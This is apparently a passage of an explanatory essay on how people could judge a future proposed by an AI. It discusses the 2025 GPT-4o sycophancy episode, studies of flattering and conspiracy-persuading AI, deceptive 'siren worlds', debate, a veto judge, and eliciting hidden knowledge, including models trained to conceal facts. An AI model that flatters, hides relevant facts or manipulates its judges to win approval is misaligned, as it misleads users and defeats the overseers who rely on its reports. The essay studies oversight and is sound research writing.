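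The best-known case outside a laboratory is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

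OpenAI had in effect run an approval test before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the numbers. Users noticed the problem within days of the release, so people's wider judgement was a better test than the ratings. They could compare their experiences over many conversations and get the old version back, which people voting on a new civilisation might not be able to do.

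Later research suggests that people often don't mind flattery even when it harms them. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with 1,604 participants. People who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who went by these ratings would choose the flattering model.

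People can also give favourable ratings to an AI that misleads them about facts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an early version of the conspiracy study, found that participants rated the AI more positively when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. Talking to the AI that argued for the theory also increased their trust in AI more. The participants had begun unsure about the theory, and some may have enjoyed hearing a case for it more than a case against it. Similarly, a listener might rate a described world highly because she enjoys hearing about it, even if she would not enjoy living in it.

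## Ways to make approval more informative

If the engineers still want people to vote on the future their AI offers, they need unfriendly AIs to win approval less often without too many friendly ones being rejected. Proposals range from searching less hard for attractive worlds to finding out what information the AI has about them.

### Searching less hard

To avoid siren and marketing worlds, Armstrong proposed *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. The inspectors would set a standard, such as "really great", and choose at random among the worlds that meet it. A random choice will usually miss the rare deceptive worlds that a search for the highest score would pick.

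Another version keeps the ranking but limits the number of candidates. Armstrong thought that the best of a thousand random worlds would probably not be deceptive, but probably wouldn't be any good either, and that finding a good one might take a trillion. In one example he supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. If these frequencies are *p* and *s*, a sample of *N* worlds contains an acceptable world and no deceptive one with probability

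P(success) ≈ (1 − e^(−*Np*)) × e^(−*Ns*)

The best sample size is ln(1 + *p*/*s*)/*p*, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁰¹ worlds, and the chance of failure is then less than one in 10¹⁸. A commenter suggested taking the first world that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. It lowers the chance of choosing a deceptive world to *s*/(*p* + *s*), about one in 10²⁰. Both risks are this small only under the assumption that acceptable worlds are 10²⁰ times as common as deceptive ones. If the two were equally common, the first world to pass would be deceptive half the time.

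Armstrong also suggested considering only realistic worlds. If people face 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 very different AIs, there are 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. That is too few to make a deceptive world likely, and because the decisions matter, some of the futures should be good. One commenter said this might work better than a random sample of the same size because people with human values would be acting in all these futures, so human values would already have shaped them. Armstrong added that the approach requires that none of the 25 AIs be trying to impress the inspectors.

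Commenters doubted that a lower standard would help much. It would let in worse worlds as well as better ones, and it would not improve the features that inspectors fail to check. If most of the worlds that pass inspection neglect friendship, one chosen at random from them probably will too. One commenter was horrified by the idea of making up for a wrong goal by pursuing it less effectively.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 "quantilizer" at least limits the risk of picking a disastrous option. It starts with a source of options that people already trust, such as the plans a human team might propose, ranks the options by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Each option is therefore no more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted source. If one plan in a billion is disastrous and the quantilizer picks from the top thousandth, the risk of disaster is at most one in a million.

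The engineers get their candidate worlds from the AI they are testing. If a hostile AI supplies every world on the list, choosing one at random does not help.

### A judge who can only say no

In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the AI works out what humanity's extrapolated wishes would lead to. A tolerant, broad-minded "last judge" might then look at the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. The judge could not ask for changes.

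This should catch blunders in the AI's design. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learned to make people smile and goes on to fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Nobody designed that outcome to please a judge, so a judge would easily reject it.

Suppose 20 percent of the outcomes that reach the judge are bad. The judge rejects 90 percent of these, but also 30 percent of the good ones, because good futures can be shocking. An outcome that passes is then 97 percent likely to be good. But if the AI had been aiming for the judge's approval, and 95 percent of bad outcomes got through, that likelihood would be only 75 percent, lower than the 80 percent that were good before judging.

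A veto also becomes weaker if the engineers respond to every no by adjusting the AI and asking again. If each bad outcome has a 1 percent chance of getting past the judge, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred will. The engineers would be searching for something the judge accepts, even if they didn't mean to.

Yudkowsky's own objection was that people in the past would have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He also imagined a future that lets infants develop into something other than adult humans. The judge would see the grieving parents, read learned philosophical arguments for the policy, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect to answer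 ten such questions correctly himself.

He left open whether the plan needs a last judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. The programmers would therefore have to confirm that the AI was significantly better than them at checking whether a friendly AI works. If they could, a human judge might add little except the risk of a mistaken rejection.

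The judge also depends on whoever selects what to show. If the AI does this, the judge might never learn of the curfew.

### Letting another AI argue against the description

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs to debate each other. Two AIs take turns making short statements in defense of different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Each AI wants to win, so if one praises the city's food supply, the other has a reason to bring up the curfew. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would be harder in this game than refuting a lie.

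The opponent also saves the judge work. Someone who asks one AI for a plan, then for its flaws, then for replies to those flaws, soon has too much to examine. With ten possible responses at every step, six steps produce a million lines of argument. In a debate, the debaters follow only the line they think will decide the matter. In the theory of computation, a judge limited to quick checks can verify answers that have short proofs, which covers the class of problems called NP. Irving and his co-authors showed that perfectly played debates would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. In 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues showed that the judge needs to inspect very little of such a debate, because the number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

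In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, two opposing debaters argued about which digit an image showed. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The judge was a simple program that saw only the revealed pixels. It recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose the six.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read, with software confirming which quotations were genuine. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent and language-model judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year, with language models as judges, and found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no information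 that the judge lacked.

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, voters already have opinions. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with differing prior beliefs to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AIs debate were up to about ten percentage points more accurate than those who talked with a single AI adviser. Even people who began with mistaken beliefs became somewhat more accurate.

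Debate should be especially useful against an honest speaker who leaves things out. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between speakers with opposed interests can lead even a naive listener to the decision she would make with full information, if the speakers know the facts and can prove them. She no longer has to work out what a speaker's omissions imply, because an opponent will supply the missing facts.

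An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. Suppose one step in a hundred-step argument is false, and neither debater can find it. If the honest debater has to point to a mistake, she will probably choose a sound step and lose.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in 2025. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator can cast doubt on the whole argument without finding the false step. If it gives each of the hundred steps a 99 percent chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound. Brown-Cohen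 and his co-authors proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent. Their proof requires arguments that do not depend on tiny differences between probabilities, and a case for a new civilisation might well depend on them.

The judge may also have weaknesses that no argument can repair. In a forum discussion of debate, one participant imagined a debater who is about to lose and claims that its opponent is hacking the judge's mind. If the claim is true, the judge should read nothing more from the opponent, but if it is false, the judge needs to read the opponent's reply. Someone suggested that the judge should stop listening whenever a debater asks, and give that debater a 25 percent chance of winning. This rule discourages false alarms, but a debater caught hacking would still win 75 percent of the time. A defender of debate replied that debaters should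 have to expose an attack through argument, without ending the conversation early. That works against a misleading story but not against Armstrong's coloured flashes.

Both debaters are also trained to persuade the judge. Someone can check a factual claim, such as whether the city has a curfew, but if the debaters disagree about whether a world without wild places is worth having, the judge can only decide who made the better case. The language experiments don't test disagreements about value, because they used questions whose correct answers the researchers knew.

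Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn of a related danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much safety research involves tasks that are hard to supervise, so AIs doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. A second AI with the same blind spots would miss the same errors. *Foom & Doom 2*, a forum post about AIs that learn far more independently than current language models, argues that using AIs to help supervise such systems is unlikely to work.

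### Judges who don't hear the speech

The engineers could separate the people who listen to the AI from the people who decide. Before the AI says anything, the deciders would write down what a future must contain to get their approval. Afterwards they would see only whether the proposed world meets each condition. This would prevent approvals that depend on clever wording, coloured flashes or a slow change in the listener's values.

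A world can meet every condition on the list and still be terrible. *Restrictions that are hard to hack* compares this to a parent who sends a child to play quietly and promises to check. The child knows that the parent will look in briefly at midnight. She can pass the check by playing quietly the whole time, or by making as much noise as she likes until 23:59, keeping quiet for two minutes and starting again.

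Random checks would catch this child. If she were noisy half the time, she would pass five independent checks only about 3 percent of the time. But unpredictable checks don't help if the condition is badly chosen. Suppose an AI has to cure cancer so that nobody complains about its plans a hundred years later. It could succeed by killing everyone. Requiring human hearts to keep beating would rule out many more disasters, but it would still allow a world in which everyone is permanently unconscious.

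Deciders who fix their conditions in advance also can't learn anything from the AI. They would reject a world whose best features they hadn't thought to ask for, even if a short explanation would have given them good reasons to accept it. And if the AI supplies the answers about whether a world meets their conditions, they are still relying on its honesty.

Armstrong's *Assessors that are hard to seduce* concerns the same weakness in human judges. One way to test for it is to have AIs argue for contradictory conclusions under the same rules. If an assessor approves of both arguments, her approval is no evidence for either conclusion. But an assessor who passes this test may still be unreliable. If she always prefers the world with more parks, she will never contradict herself, but she will still approve of the city under curfew.

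### Testing what people have learned

Armstrong's *Humans as a truth channel* keeps the conversation with the AI but changes what the AI is rewarded for. A first AI explains something to a person, such as what the world would be like if a certain event happened. A second AI then asks her a yes-or-no question about it, and both AIs get a score based on whether she answers correctly.

The system picks the question at random from a large collection, and the first AI doesn't know which it will be, so its best strategy is to give her a good general understanding. The second AI receives the question in technical form and has to put it in words she can follow. It cannot examine her or talk with her beforehand, because it might then extract what the first AI had meant without her understanding anything. To save time, the engineers could run the whole test for only one explanation in a thousand, as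 long as the first AI always acts as if its score depends on it.

A listener's approval would no longer raise the AI's score, and leaving out the curfew could lower it. The test would therefore prevent many approvals that depend on ignorance, even when every statement the listener hears is true.

How well it does this depends on the questions. If only one in 10,000 concerns the curfew, an AI that leaves her completely wrong about it loses at most 0.01 percent of its expected score. If more of the questions were about buses, the AI would score higher by spending that time explaining the bus timetable. The engineers could give important questions more weight, but only if they knew which questions were important.

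Armstrong's method also requires someone to know the right answers. It needs a formal definition of what the questions are about, which may be possible for a forecast that people can later compare with events. For a civilisation that doesn't exist yet, the best source of answers may be the AI that designed it. Armstrong assumes that the first AI cannot directly hack the listener, and leaves for later how the method would handle siren worlds.

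### Finding out what the AI knows

An AI that designed the city presumably has information about the curfew, even if it doesn't mention it. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, called the problem of getting such information out of an AI *eliciting latent knowledge*.

In ARC's example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. The owners can watch through a camera, but a thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model of the vault may represent the theft even though the camera shows nothing wrong. The owners want to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

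The owners can train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. The reporter they want translates what the AI knows into plain language. But another reporter would do equally well in training by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two would give different answers only when a trick fools the person, and those are the cases where the owners need help. They can't easily correct the second reporter, because they don't know that it has made a mistake.

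The same thing could happen in the engineers' hall. If asked whether people in a siren world are happy, the first kind of reporter would describe their suffering, while the second would predict what a careful inspector would conclude and say that they were happy. A working solution would therefore prevent the false approvals that matter most, in which even a thorough inspector would find nothing wrong.

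ARC offered prizes for ideas in 2022. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but none of them solved the problem in general.

Experiments on language models have had some success with simpler versions. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answers from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful behaviour, on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, and 75 percent for questions harder than those used to train the probe.

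In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, tailored its answers to the user's sex but would not state it when asked. The researchers could often recover the secret by writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue.

In both studies the researchers had chosen what the models would hide, so they could check their findings. The engineers would have to ask about a world that only the AI understands, and an AI capable of designing such a world might represent it in concepts that have no simple translation. Doing well on harder questions is encouraging, but it is a much bigger step to succeed on questions that no human can answer. ARC later worked on mathematical explanations of a network's behavior, hoping to detect when the network gives its usual answer for an unusual reason. In the vault example,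 the camera would show a diamond because there was a picture of one in front of the lens.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for building a different kind of AI from the start. This "Scientist AI" would aim to model what is true and be honest about its uncertainty, without trying to please people. It would have no reason to select facts for their effect on a vote. The engineers would still need evidence that they had built such an AI, and its approval rating couldn't provide this evidence.

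Even a perfect AI reporter answers only the questions people ask it. A listener who never thinks to ask about curfews could ask whether the description leaves out anything that would change her vote. To answer, the reporter has to predict how she would react to facts she hasn't heard, and decide whether to count only her immediate reaction or what she would think after long reflection. Counting what she would think after reflection requires a standard of ideal deliberation that nobody has defined. The reporter could also tell her that the city's inhabitants live in constant pleasure and have no friends, but she would still have to decide whether that was a good way to live.

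### Combining the repairs

| Repair | What it assumes | Does it work if the speaker is honest but selects? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching less hard | Acceptable worlds far outnumber deceptive ones, and the AI doesn't supply the candidates | Partly: it makes a deceptive world less likely but reveals nothing about the one chosen |
| Last judge | Nothing in the process aims at the judge's approval | Only if the judge can look beyond what the speaker shows |
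| Debate | The opponent knows what is missing, and the judge can follow the argument | Often, because the opponent gains by supplying missing facts |
| Conditions fixed in advance | The conditions capture what people care about, and someone can check them | Yes for the facts on the list, no for the rest |
| Truth channel | The questions cover what matters, and someone knows the answers | Yes for the facts that the questions cover |
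| Eliciting latent knowledge | Training can produce a reporter that reveals what the AI knows | Yes, if people ask the right questions |

Because these methods depend on different assumptions, the engineers could use several together. They might write down their conditions first, have a second AI criticize the description, test what the listeners had learned, and then hold the vote. If each of three tests independently let through one bad world in ten, together they would let through one in a thousand.

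The tests won't be fully independent if they all rely on the same people. The engineers would also have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow before they stopped adjusting the AI and trying again.
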